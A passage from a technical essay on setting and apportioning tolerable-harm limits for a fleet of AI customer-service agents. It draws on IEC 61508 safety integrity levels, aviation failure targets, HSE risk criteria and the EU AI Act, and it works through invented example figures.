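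Waymo defends its benchmark by saying that it measures the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now. It has also compared its cars with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but only for avoiding collisions, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Waymo's lead is so large that the choice between these two benchmarks hardly affects it, but for a system only slightly better than the average person, the choice would determine whether it beat the benchmark.

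There is a serious argument for deploying a machine as soon as it is better than people. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled this policy for driverless cars and found that it prevented more harm than waiting for a much safer system. But the argument depends on the machine replacing human work. A driverless trip that replaces a human one cuts expected injury crashes by about 82%, whereas a trip nobody would otherwise have made adds a little risk. Agents are so cheap to run that they may do a lot of work nobody would otherwise have done.

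Suppose the invented company's former staff caused one serious harm in every 2 million tasks. At the fleet's volume of 182.5 million tasks a year, that rate would produce about 91 serious harms a year, so the human standard would allow a ceiling about nine times the ceiling of 10. The company should rely on that figure cautiously, because it probably has no good record of its staff's mistakes. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, and an email to the wrong customer is easier to overlook than a crash.

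An average also doesn't show whether mistakes come in clusters, and agents that share a bad instruction are more prone to clustered mistakes than employees working separately. It is therefore sensible to require that the fleet at least match the human average, but meeting that standard is not enough to justify a ceiling on total harm. Waymo takes a similar view of its own data and uses a separate review before release to decide whether its cars are safe enough.

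### Weighing cost against benefit

A company can also calculate the failure rate at which harm cancels out the benefit of using the agents:

break-even rate = benefit per task ÷ cost per harm

Suppose each task saves the invented company $0.50 compared with paying staff, and each serious harm costs it $20,000 in losses, compensation and investigation. The company then breaks even at one serious harm per 40,000 tasks, or about 4,560 a year.

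This would be a terrible ceiling, because at that rate the agents do as much harm as good. The company can set a better one by considering safeguards one at a time and stopping when the next would cost more than the harm it prevents. The options below and the money figures in this example are invented.

| Safeguard, added in order | Serious harms a year afterwards | Extra cost a year | Cost per harm prevented |
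|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | – | – |
| Software checks the recipient of private data | 50 | $400,000 | $2,000 |
| A second model reviews large payments | 10 | $600,000 | $15,000 |
| Staff approve both | 4 | $3 million | $500,000 |

At $20,000 per harm, the first two safeguards are worth buying and the third is not, which leaves 10 harms a year. The ALARP test would probably give the same result. It requires a company to spend more than the harm is worth, but the third safeguard costs 25 times as much as the harm it prevents, which most people would call grossly disproportionate.

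How much total harm a company should tolerate depends on the price it puts on harm. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive valued preventing a death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of new roads, and used higher values for risks that people especially dread. It stressed that the figure was neither what a life is worth nor what a court would award. Benefits can be just as hard to price. Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators had set limits by systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators were a notable exception, but they measured benefits by company revenue, which would leave out much of what AI might contribute, such as scientific discoveries.

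HSE has two further objections to relying on cost and benefit alone. Some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable whatever the benefit, and the method sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any amount of harm. HSE therefore sets an upper limit first and weighs costs and benefits only for risks below it.

Cost-benefit analysis is least reliable when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare but enormous losses make up much of the average. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 serious incidents cost $20,000, but one exposes most of the customer database and costs $100 million. The average cost is then about $120,000, six times the usual cost. At ten incidents a year, the company has a 90% chance of going a decade without a $100 million incident. If it does, its records will show an average of $20,000, and it will calculate a break-even rate six times too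 high. With the correct average, the third safeguard costs only about four times the loss it prevents, which makes it harder to dismiss.

Real losses may not divide so neatly into ordinary ones and disasters. Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(loss > *x*) = (*m* ÷ *x*)^*α*

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and *α* measures how quickly large losses become rare. If *α* is greater than 1, the average loss is *αm* ÷ (*α* − 1). That is three times the smallest loss if *α* is 1.5, and eleven times if it is 1.1. If *α* is 1 or less, the average has no finite value. A company with records of a few dozen incidents could hardly tell 1.1 from 1.5, so it can't know its average loss to within a factor of three.

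A company can lose only what it owns. If a disaster costs more than that, the company goes bankrupt and its customers bear the rest. Its managers have no financial reason to count those losses, so the company's own calculation can understate total harm. The best response is to use cost-benefit analysis for ordinary losses and to limit the frequency of disasters separately, as HSE and the Dutch nuclear regulator do.

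### Limits in law, contracts and insurance

The EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk from some AI systems to be acceptable, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. Its Article 9, reproduced in full in the European Commission's *Article 9*, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers will have to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and control those they can't eliminate. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

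The European Commission's draft AI Act required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised the draft as unworkable. They wanted the law to consider reasonableness, costs and benefits, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. The final Act is somewhat milder. According to *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, further guidance is still needed, and technical standards will probably settle some of the details.

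An ordinary customer service fleet would probably not count as high-risk. If the invented company had to comply with Article 9 anyway, the requirement to consider each hazard would still be useful, because a total of 10 harms that seemed acceptable might not be if all 10 came from a single known fault. Regulators have to be careful when they divide limits among hazards. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US authorities once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million. The overall limit barely changed, but a launch could now carry more risk from one danger if it carried less from another.

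A company also can't use its harm ceiling as a defence in court. Under EU data protection law, emailing one customer's financial history to another is a breach however rarely it happens, and each of the ten people harmed can still complain even though the ceiling allowed for those errors.

Koessler and colleagues propose numerical limits for AI, but these are meant for decisions such as whether to release one of the most capable general-purpose models. A risk threshold might, for example, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. In 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could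 still define those thresholds by capabilities.

Limits on risk address harm directly. They let companies measure different dangers in the same units, which makes it easier to spend safety money where it does the most good. They also leave companies free to find better safeguards. The main difficulty is estimating the risk, because there are few past disasters to learn from and a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions, mainly by helping companies choose capability thresholds, but not to determine decisions until the estimates improve.

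A fleet operator has the advantage of ten million actions a day, from which it can soon measure how often agents cause minor failures. But those actions provide almost no evidence about a disaster that should happen only once in 5,000 years.

Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in absolute numbers rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The invented company's ceiling is simpler, since it counts every serious harm the agents cause without subtracting the harm human staff would have done.

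A company can get a number more directly from contracts and insurance. A large client might write a maximum number of data leaks into its contract and leave if the company exceeded it. An insurer might agree to pay claims of up to $1 million a year, which would cover 50 harms at the hypothetical cost of $20,000 each. Ten harms would be well within that limit, but the same policy would cover only 1% of the $100 million disaster.

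Insurance is also better at pricing harm than at limiting it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses an old actuarial technique that combines a fleet's own claims record with a rate from elsewhere, giving the record more weight as it grows. This is a sensible way to charge for a new risk, but an insurer can make money from a fleet that harms many people if the premium is high enough, and it has no reason to count harms for which nobody claims.

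### Who decides and who bears the harm

Whichever method the invented company uses, its managers choose the inputs and the company keeps most of the savings. At $0.50 a task, it saves about $91 million a year. Paying $20,000 to each of ten victims would cost $200,000, or about 0.2% of that. Customers may get faster service or lower prices, but each benefits only a little, while ten people suffer a loss that nobody can fully repair. Some of the ten may not be customers, such as a relative whose details appear in someone else's file.

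The chemical industry has faced this problem for decades. *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* notes that one group may receive the benefits while another is exposed to the harm. It says that in Britain, Parliament decides, with expert advice and after consulting both groups, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the decision. HSE's limits also reflect the difference between the groups by allowing workers ten times as much risk as members of the public on whom someone else imposes it.

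Koessler and colleagues likewise think that regulators should ideally set the limits for AI, because some of the harm companies cause falls on other people. They accept that companies may have to set limits in the meantime. The same seems right for the invented fleet. Its managers can't wait for a regulator to set a limit, but they can ask customers what they would tolerate, publish the limit with the reasons for it, and give somebody outside the business unit the power to enforce it.

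They should also expect the public to judge by more than the number of harms. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, in southern England. Deaths at activity centres had been rare, and the government normally kept licensing for much more dangerous businesses, such as explosives factories and nuclear plants. But a public consultation showed strong support for licensing the centres, and the rules came into force in 1996. People expected a very high standard of care from organisations that look after children. Customers may expect similar care from a company that holds their money and private records, and a single shocking case could make a ceiling of 10 look far too high.

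## Turning the ceiling into a rate per action

The invented company tolerates 10 serious irreversible harms a year, but its engineers can't judge an individual action against a yearly total. They need a target rate, the highest acceptable probability of failure per action:

target rate = harm ceiling ÷ yearly exposure

The target rate is the yearly ceiling divided by exposure, which is the number of opportunities to fail. The hypothetical fleet takes 80,000 irreversible actions a day, or 29.2 million a year. Its ceiling is 10 people seriously harmed a year, so its target rate is 10 ÷ 29.2 million, or about 3.4 in 10 million. That allows the agents to seriously harm at most one person for every 2.9 million irreversible actions.

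This calculation assumes that serious harm comes only from irreversible actions, although an ordinary mistake can also become permanent if nobody notices it in time. Any such harm counts toward the same limit of 10. The calculation also assumes that each bad action harms one person. If bad actions harmed two people on average, the company could allow only half as many.

The same ceiling produces very different rates depending on the unit of exposure. All the figures in this table are invented.

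| Unit of exposure | Number a year | Serious harms allowed per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Any action | 3.65 billion | 2.7 in a billion |
| Task of 20 actions | 182.5 million | 5.5 in 100 million |
| Irreversible action | 29.2 million | 3.4 in 10 million |
| Hour of one agent's work | 87.6 million | 1.1 in 10 million |
| Hour of the whole fleet's work | 8,760 | 1.1 in 1,000 |

The target also needs a margin for bad luck. If harms are independent and the fleet fails at exactly the target rate, it will average 10 harms a year but exceed 10 in about 42% of years. To have a 95% chance of staying within the ceiling in a given year, the fleet must average about 6.2 harms a year, or 2.1 per 10 million actions. If failures cluster, the margin would need to be larger. The company should treat 3.4 per 10 million as a limit and design its agents to fail less often than that.

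Industrial safety engineers and aircraft designers have set limits on rare failures for decades, and their schemes offer a check on whether this rate is strict or lax. (Whether a company can show by testing that it meets such a low rate is a separate problem.)

### Safety functions and integrity levels

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. It applies to safety functions, which are specific tasks that keep equipment safe or make it safe when something goes wrong.

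In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers have to lift to clean the blade. The safety function is to cut the power and apply the brake whenever the cover rises by 5 mm or more, so that the blade stops within a second. Engineers also have to decide how reliably this must happen, based on how badly the blade could injure someone and how often workers lift the cover.

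Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines a dangerous failure as one that could put the safety system in a hazardous state or leave it unable to do its job. Only dangerous failures count against a limit on serious harm. If a brake is meant to stop a blade when its cover opens, failing to stop the blade is a dangerous failure, while engaging with the cover shut is a safe one, although it interrupts the work. For a check on an agent's payments, letting a refund go to a stranger is a dangerous failure and blocking a legitimate refund is a safe one.

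The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Each level has two ranges of permitted failure, one for functions that people rarely need and one for functions in frequent or constant use. Rausand gives the ranges as follows.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure each time the function is needed | High demand or continuous: probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
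|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

IEC's guide assigns SIL 2 to the blade's brake. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Concepts and Requirements* that railway signalling often has to meet SIL 4.

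The ranges stop at SIL 4 because IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, doesn't allow a target below 1 in 100,000 per demand or 1 in a billion per hour for a single system. IEC considers these limits the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present, though simpler ones may do better.

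### Why a busy agent belongs in the per-hour column

A function counts as low demand if people need it no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as engineers test it for hidden faults. A function that exceeds either limit belongs in the per-hour column. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces IEC's explanations, gives the burner control of a furnace and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as examples of continuous use.

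For a low-demand function, the frequency of accidents depends on how often people need it:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand

A shutdown system that fails one time in ten, on a plant that needs it once a year, will allow an accident about once in ten years. If a function in constant use fails, such as a furnace control, the furnace is in danger almost at once, so the rate of dangerous failures is also the rate of dangerous events, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year, where the SIL 1 limit of 1 in 10 allows 0.1 accidents a year and the limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour allows 0.088.

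The invented fleet takes about 3,333 irreversible actions an hour, which is far above low demand. If the company used the low-demand column anyway, it could describe its agents as SIL 4 while they failed on 1 in 10,000 irreversible actions, causing 2,920 serious harms a year. Even at the strictest figure in the column, 1 in 100,000, the agents would cause 292.

In the per-hour column, the loosest permitted rate is 1 in 100,000 per hour. If the fleet is one system, the equivalent per action is

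(1 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 3,333 = 3 in a billion per irreversible action

At that rate, the fleet would seriously harm someone about once in 11 years. The company's target is 114 times looser than that, so the fleet wouldn't qualify for even the lowest SIL. Yet the same target is 29 times stricter than the lowest failure probability per demand in the standard. The agents have to be extremely reliable on each action to reach a yearly total that a safety engineer would consider poor.

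That doesn't show that a ceiling of 10 is too high. Companies can use IEC 61508 to protect equipment or prevent serious economic losses, but like HSE's limits, it mainly concerns worse harms than the company's, such as physical injury. If the agents controlled medical or industrial equipment and the 10 harms were injuries, the comparison would be a strong reason to reject the ceiling.

The per-hour column also assumes that a failure persists, as when a broken brake stays broken until somebody repairs it. That doesn't quite fit an agent, which can misdirect one email and handle the next thousand correctly. It is more natural to measure an agent's failures per action and then multiply by the number of actions per hour, provided the company knows both numbers. An hourly failure rate for an agent is misleading unless it is quoted with the number of actions the agent takes per hour.

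### One system or 10,000?

If each of the 10,000 agents is its own system, SIL 1 permits each of them up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Together they could cause 0.1 serious harms an hour, or 876 a year. That is 10,000 times the harm the same standard permits when all the agents count as one system.

The result for the company's own ceiling also depends on whether the fleet counts as 10,000 systems or as one. Shared among 10,000 systems, 10 harms a year is 1.1 in 10 million per agent-hour, which is near the strict end of the numerical range for SIL 2. If the fleet counts as one system, the same ceiling misses SIL 1 by a factor of 114. A supplier could truthfully report either result.

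There is a reasonable case for counting agents separately. A factory with 10,000 bladed machines has a safety brake on each one, and nobody expects each brake to be 10,000 times more reliable than a brake in a small workshop. The risk to one worker or customer doesn't depend on how many others there are, which is also true under a percentage budget.

The case for treating the agents as one system is that they share nearly everything that could make them fail, including their model, instructions and tools. IEC's guide defines a safety-related system as all the parts needed to carry out the safety function, from sensor to final actuator, including any critical human actions. The shared model is one of those parts. Agents that share a model also can't meet Rausand's standard for independent layers of protection, which requires engineers to demonstrate that no single cause could make several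 layers fail together (common-cause failure).

Even a small proportion of shared-cause failures can make a pair of safeguards much less reliable. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group, considers two valves on a pipeline, either of which can stop the flow. It assumes that 10% of valve failures have a cause that affects both, and finds that the pair fails about once in 950 demands. If the failures were entirely independent, the same formula would give about one failure in 8,000 demands. Shared causes therefore account for about nine tenths of the pair's failures. Nobody has published an equivalent percentage for agents that share a model, but it is probably higher than 10%.

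A company can avoid most of this dispute by counting harm across the whole deployment, as the invented company does. Ten people harmed is the same total whether one system harmed them or ten did. The definition matters again when a supplier offers agents with a stated SIL or failure rate. The buyer should ask whether the figure applies to one agent or to all of them and, if it applies to one, multiply the failure rate by the number of agents.

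### One failure in a billion flight hours

The best-known target of this kind comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is a particular effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults causes it.

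American and European regulators reached the figure from past accidents. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one system-related accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

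(1 ÷ 1 million) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The regulators took the last step for convenience, because otherwise nobody could say whether one system was safe enough until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. They acknowledged that the number 100 was arbitrary.

Large fleets accumulate flight hours quickly. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million hours a year. At the limit of one occurrence per billion hours, any one of the 100 conditions would occur about once in 333 years, but all of them together would cause an accident about every three years.

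Less severe conditions have looser limits.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, with possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
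| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. If the invented company copied that ratio, its limit of 10 serious harms a year would imply a limit of 1,000 cases of limited lasting harm. It shouldn't adopt the limit of 1,000 just because the ratio produces it, since nothing about refunds and emails makes 100 the right ratio. But the table is a useful model for setting separate limits that tighten steeply with severity.

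The company's ceiling happens to be close to aviation's total allowance if an hour of one agent's work counts as a flight hour. That allowance is one system-related accident per 10 million hours, or about nine a year over the fleet's 87.6 million agent-hours. The equivalence is hard to defend, though, because an airliner carries hundreds of people, while an agent-hour consists of about 42 actions, most of them harmless.

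The regulators' derivation is harder to copy than their number. They had decades of accident records, but the invented company has no reliable count of the harm its former staff caused, let alone the share due to each kind of mistake. Aviation's allowance also grows with the hours flown, while the company's total is fixed. If the company assumed, as arbitrarily as the regulators did, that its agents could cause serious harm in 100 distinct ways and divided its ceiling equally among them, each would be allowed a rate of 3.4 per billion irreversible actions.

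Aviation's other requirement, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, transfers better to agents. An aircraft designer can't leave one component as the only protection against a crash just because it has an excellent record. Likewise, a company shouldn't let one model's decision be the only protection against exposing its customer database to the public, even if the model has never made that mistake.

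Aviation also shows the risk of shared designs. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019 after the same flight-control software reacted to faulty sensor readings. Both crashes had a cause in the design that every aircraft of that type shared.

### Can software have a failure rate?

One objection to this calculation is that a number such as 3.4 in 10 million may mean nothing for software. IEC 61508 distinguishes systematic failures from random hardware failures, which come from ageing and stress and happen at unpredictable times, as when a valve wears out. Rausand describes a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can eliminate. A software bug is a systematic failure because it produces the same fault whenever the same conditions arise.

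Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, another reprint of IEC's explanations, says that engineers don't widely accept ordinary reliability analysis for such failures. They can generally calculate whether a system meets its SIL only for random hardware failures, so they assess software by how developers specified, designed and checked it. "SIL 2 software" therefore means software built with methods suitable for a SIL 2 function, and doesn't imply that anyone has measured its failure rate.

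The 2025 draft keeps this position. It says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but lets a company that has met all the standard's requirements treat the numerical target as achieved. Aviation's software standard, DO-178, takes a similar approach. It sets levels of rigour for development and warns against converting them into failure rates. Microchip's *Rationale*, a chip maker's comparison of safety standards, lines up these levels with SILs and failures per billion hours, which could easily give the impression that they can be converted.

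By these definitions, an agent emailing the wrong customer is a systematic failure. The company can't calculate the rate of such failures from tables of component wear. It also can't use the usual alternative, because developers train a language model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line from a specification.

The reply is that software can have a failure probability over a defined pattern of use. A bug is deterministic, but the situations that trigger it arrive unpredictably. Write *q*(*x*) for the share of actions that occur in situation *x*, and *f*(*x*) for the chance that the agent fails in that situation. The overall probability of failure per action is then

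*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all situations. For an ordinary program, *f*(*x*) is usually either 0 or 1. A language model often picks its words partly at random, so *f*(*x*) can lie anywhere in between. Either way, *p* is a real quantity that a company can estimate by counting failures. The standard itself leaves some room for this view, since Part 7 of IEC's 2010 edition includes an annex on a probabilistic approach, as guidance and not as a requirement.

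The reply is right about what a failure rate can mean, and it justifies keeping the target rate as a goal. But *p* depends on the workload as well as the agent, so it can change while the agent stays the same. Suppose one in 1,000 of the invented fleet's irreversible actions involves a jointly held account, and the agents cause serious harm in 1 in 10,000 of these and in 2.4 in 10 million of the rest. The overall rate is 3.4 in 10 million, which just meets the target. If the company then wins a contract that raises the share of irreversible actions involving joint accounts to one in 100, the same agents will cause serious harm at an overall rate of 12 in 10 million, or 36 times a year instead of 10.

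Engineers call a change in the inputs "data drift". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, attributes it to causes such as seasonal changes, unexpected input from operators and gaps in the training data. It recommends that companies look for sources of drift when they analyse risks. It warns that if a model keeps changing after release, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

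Updates can change agents more abruptly. A new model version may alter *f*(*x*) in every situation at once, including ones the old version handled perfectly, so a good record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Even a small change to the instructions or tools could do the same.

Attackers are an even harder problem. An average over ordinary use gives almost no weight to an email written to trick an agent into revealing private data, but an attacker who finds wording that works can send it thousands of times. His choices determine *q*(*x*), and the company can't predict them from ordinary traffic, so it should set separate limits for deliberate attacks.

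A usable target must therefore state the conditions under which it applies. For the invented fleet, the target might be at most 3.4 serious harms per 10 million irreversible actions, for a named model version with its current instructions and tools, working on the current mix of tasks and not under deliberate attack. If any of these conditions changes, the company needs new evidence that the agents still meet the target.

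### What the new AI standards add

TR 5469 is the main attempt so far to extend functional safety to AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing methods can deal with it.

| Class | Can developers show that it is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Not with those standards alone, but they can identify extra methods that fill the gap |
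| III | No, because nobody knows a sufficient set of methods |

According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III, because a neural network's parameters are often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. The ordinary code they run on may still be in Class I. Large language models are among the largest neural networks, so it would be hard to argue that one belongs in Class I. The choice between II and III depends on whether a company can find extra methods that are good enough for the particular task.

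The report also considers how a company uses the AI. The most demanding case is an AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system. The least demanding is an AI so well separated from the safety function that it can't affect it, and existing standards are then enough for any class. A company could move towards the least demanding case by putting the safety function in conventional software, such as a simple program that blocks private data from going to any address not on the customer's file, and assessing that program by established methods. The agent's mistakes would still affect how often the program had to act, and some harmful actions are too subtle for a simple rule to detect.

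TR 5469 is cautious about failure rates. It notes that AI models are often deterministic but their outputs can seem probabilistic in a complex environment. Engineers already use statistical assumptions for random hardware failures and for software with a long record of use. The report calls extending those assumptions to an AI's surroundings "a relatively novel approach". That wording doesn't rule out quantifying software failures, but it is far from a procedure for certifying an agent at 3.4 in 10 million.

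ISO and IEC are expanding the report into a set of documents, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN, the German standards body, says in its entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, that this part will contain requirements and that companies should use it with existing functional safety standards. The comment period for a draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

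The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on this work. Its 2025 draft covers Class I software, and Class II software if developers also meet the requirements of TS 22440. For Class III, it applies SILs only to the hardware the software runs on. If the final text keeps that wording, a company whose agents fall into Class III won't be able to get a SIL for the agents themselves, however few failures it records. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 entry for it, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

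Carmakers have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as a complement to two older standards, one for faults in a car's electronics and the other for harm when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. Most agent failures resemble the second kind, since nothing has broken when a model misreads a request. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends that developers base some of their safety requirements on shortcomings they discover in operation. This would also be sensible for a fleet of agents whose workload keeps changing.

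Researchers have started to connect measurements of agents with these standards. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes recording how often agents take unsafe actions, whether they wait for confirmation and whether people can interrupt them. It suggests that these measurements could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis under TR 5469, but says the framework is not itself a safety standard. The invented company can likewise use its target rate to set requirements for engineers and suppliers and to compare designs, but it can't yet present the number as a certified level of safety.

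## Dividing the budget among agents, checks and users

No single team controls whether the invented company stays within its limit of 10 serious harms a year. One team may run the agents that send emails while another maintains the software that screens payments, and each needs to know its share of the limit. Reliability engineers call dividing a limit this way apportionment, or allocation.

The arithmetic depends on how the parts fit together. If each part can cause harm by itself, the harms add:

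total harm = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

where *h*ᵢ is the number of harms a year from part *i*. If harm happens only when an agent makes a mistake and every check misses it, the miss rates multiply:

total harm = proposed mistakes × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ

where *m* is the share of serious mistakes that a check lets through.

*MIL-HDBK-338B*, a US Department of Defense handbook on electronic reliability, calculates that a machine that needs all 400 of its parts has a 1.8% chance of working if each part is 99% reliable. A machine that needs only one of five such parts has a 1 in 10 billion chance of failing. The handbook assumes in both cases that parts fail independently. A company can add up expected harms without that assumption, but it can multiply the miss rates of its checks only if the checks fail independently. It can therefore divide a budget among teams with much more confidence than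 it can rely on a series of checks.

### Equal shares, volume or cost

The company would do better to divide the ceiling among kinds of action, with a team responsible for each. Dividing it among the 10,000 agents would be useless, because each agent would be allowed one serious harm in 1,000 years and nobody could tell whether it was keeping to that limit.

Suppose 80% of the fleet's irreversible actions are emails, 15% are refunds and 5% are record deletions. Before any safeguards, agents make a serious mistake in one of every 100,000 actions of each kind. Halving the harm from either emails or deletions costs $100,000 a year, while halving the harm from refunds costs $300,000. Each further halving costs the same again. The table shows three ways to divide the 10 harms, using only invented figures.

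| Kind of action | Number a year | Equal shares | Shares by volume | Shares by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 23.4 million | 3.3 | 8 | 2 |
| Refunds | 4.4 million | 3.3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Deletions | 1.5 million | 3.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Yearly cost of safeguards | | $1.94 million | $2.43 million | $1.83 million |

Equal shares make sense when engineers know little about the parts. Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation*, a guide to the standard methods, gives the example of a communication system whose transmitter, receiver and coder must all work. If the system has to be 72.9% reliable, each part gets a target of 90%, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The main weakness is that the targets don't depend on how hard they are to reach. In the fleet, equal shares would also require each email to be 16 times safer than each deletion, only because agents send 16 emails for every deletion.

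Dividing the budget by volume gives every action the same target, 3.4 per 10 million. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies this rule to long chains of reasoning, dividing the permitted failures in proportion to the number of steps. An older method called AGREE, named after the American advisory group that devised it, also considers how often a part's failure brings down the whole system. In Reliability Analytics' example, a subsystem whose failures bring down the system only 10% of the time is allowed to fail about 12 times as often as it would be if every failure did so. The company could similarly allow a higher failure rate for emails that contain no private data, since they can hardly cause serious harm.

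Another method, ARINC, bases the shares on current failure rates, according to PTC's *Allocation Method*. The drawback of ARINC is that the worst performers get the largest allowance.

Setting shares by cost meets the ceiling at the lowest total cost. Messer (1970) treated allocation this way, minimising cost while the whole system still met its requirement. If *k*ᵢ is the cost of halving the harm from one kind of action, the cost of preventing one more harm is proportional to *k*ᵢ ÷ *h*ᵢ. Total cost is lowest when this ratio is the same for every kind, because otherwise the company could save money by tightening one target and loosening another. Each share is therefore proportional to *k*ᵢ, so refunds get three times the allowance of emails.

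The cheapest way to meet a reliability target can be to improve only one subsystem. In another of Reliability Analytics' examples, three subsystems with reliabilities of 95%, 95% and 97% must reach a combined reliability of 90%. Raising one of the 95% subsystems to 98% costs $16,500, while the same improvement to the other costs $81,200, so the best plan is to improve the first and leave the other two unchanged.

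In *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, Yang and Zhu (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents that work in sequence and share a limited number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In their best division, one more token would raise the logarithm of each agent's reliability by the same amount. This division beat both equal and proportional shares in a numerical example with five agents. But they assumed a known, smooth curve linking each agent's reliability to the length of its output, and a company will rarely know that curve for its own agents.

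In the invented example, equal shares cost 6% more than the cheapest division, and shares by volume cost a third more. Dividing by volume still seems the best starting point because it is easy to explain and exposes nobody to extra risk per action. A team that finds its share very expensive can then ask for part of another team's. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) allows similar trades, since it sets risk budgets for an AI system's data, hardware and models but tests only whether the total exceeds the combined budget. Such trades are reasonable only within one class of severity.

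### How much a check has to catch

At one serious mistake in 100,000 irreversible actions, the fleet's agents propose 292 a year, somewhat more than the 250 in the earlier example about buying safeguards. If a check catches 89% of them, 32 people still come to harm. To meet the ceiling, it has to catch

1 − 10 ÷ 292 = 96.6%

With the earlier margin for bad luck, which means aiming for an average of 6.2 harms, the required catch rate is 97.9%. Raising the catch rate from 89% to 96.6% cuts the share of mistakes missed from 11% to 3.4%, a drop of more than two-thirds.

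Adding another check looks easier. Two independent checks that each catch 89% would both miss 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.2%, of mistakes, leaving 3.5 harms a year. If some misses have a shared cause, as with the two pipeline valves described earlier, the result is worse. Engineers often estimate how much worse with a beta factor, β, the fraction of each check's misses that come from a cause affecting both. If each check has miss rate *m*, then

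chance that both miss = β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)²

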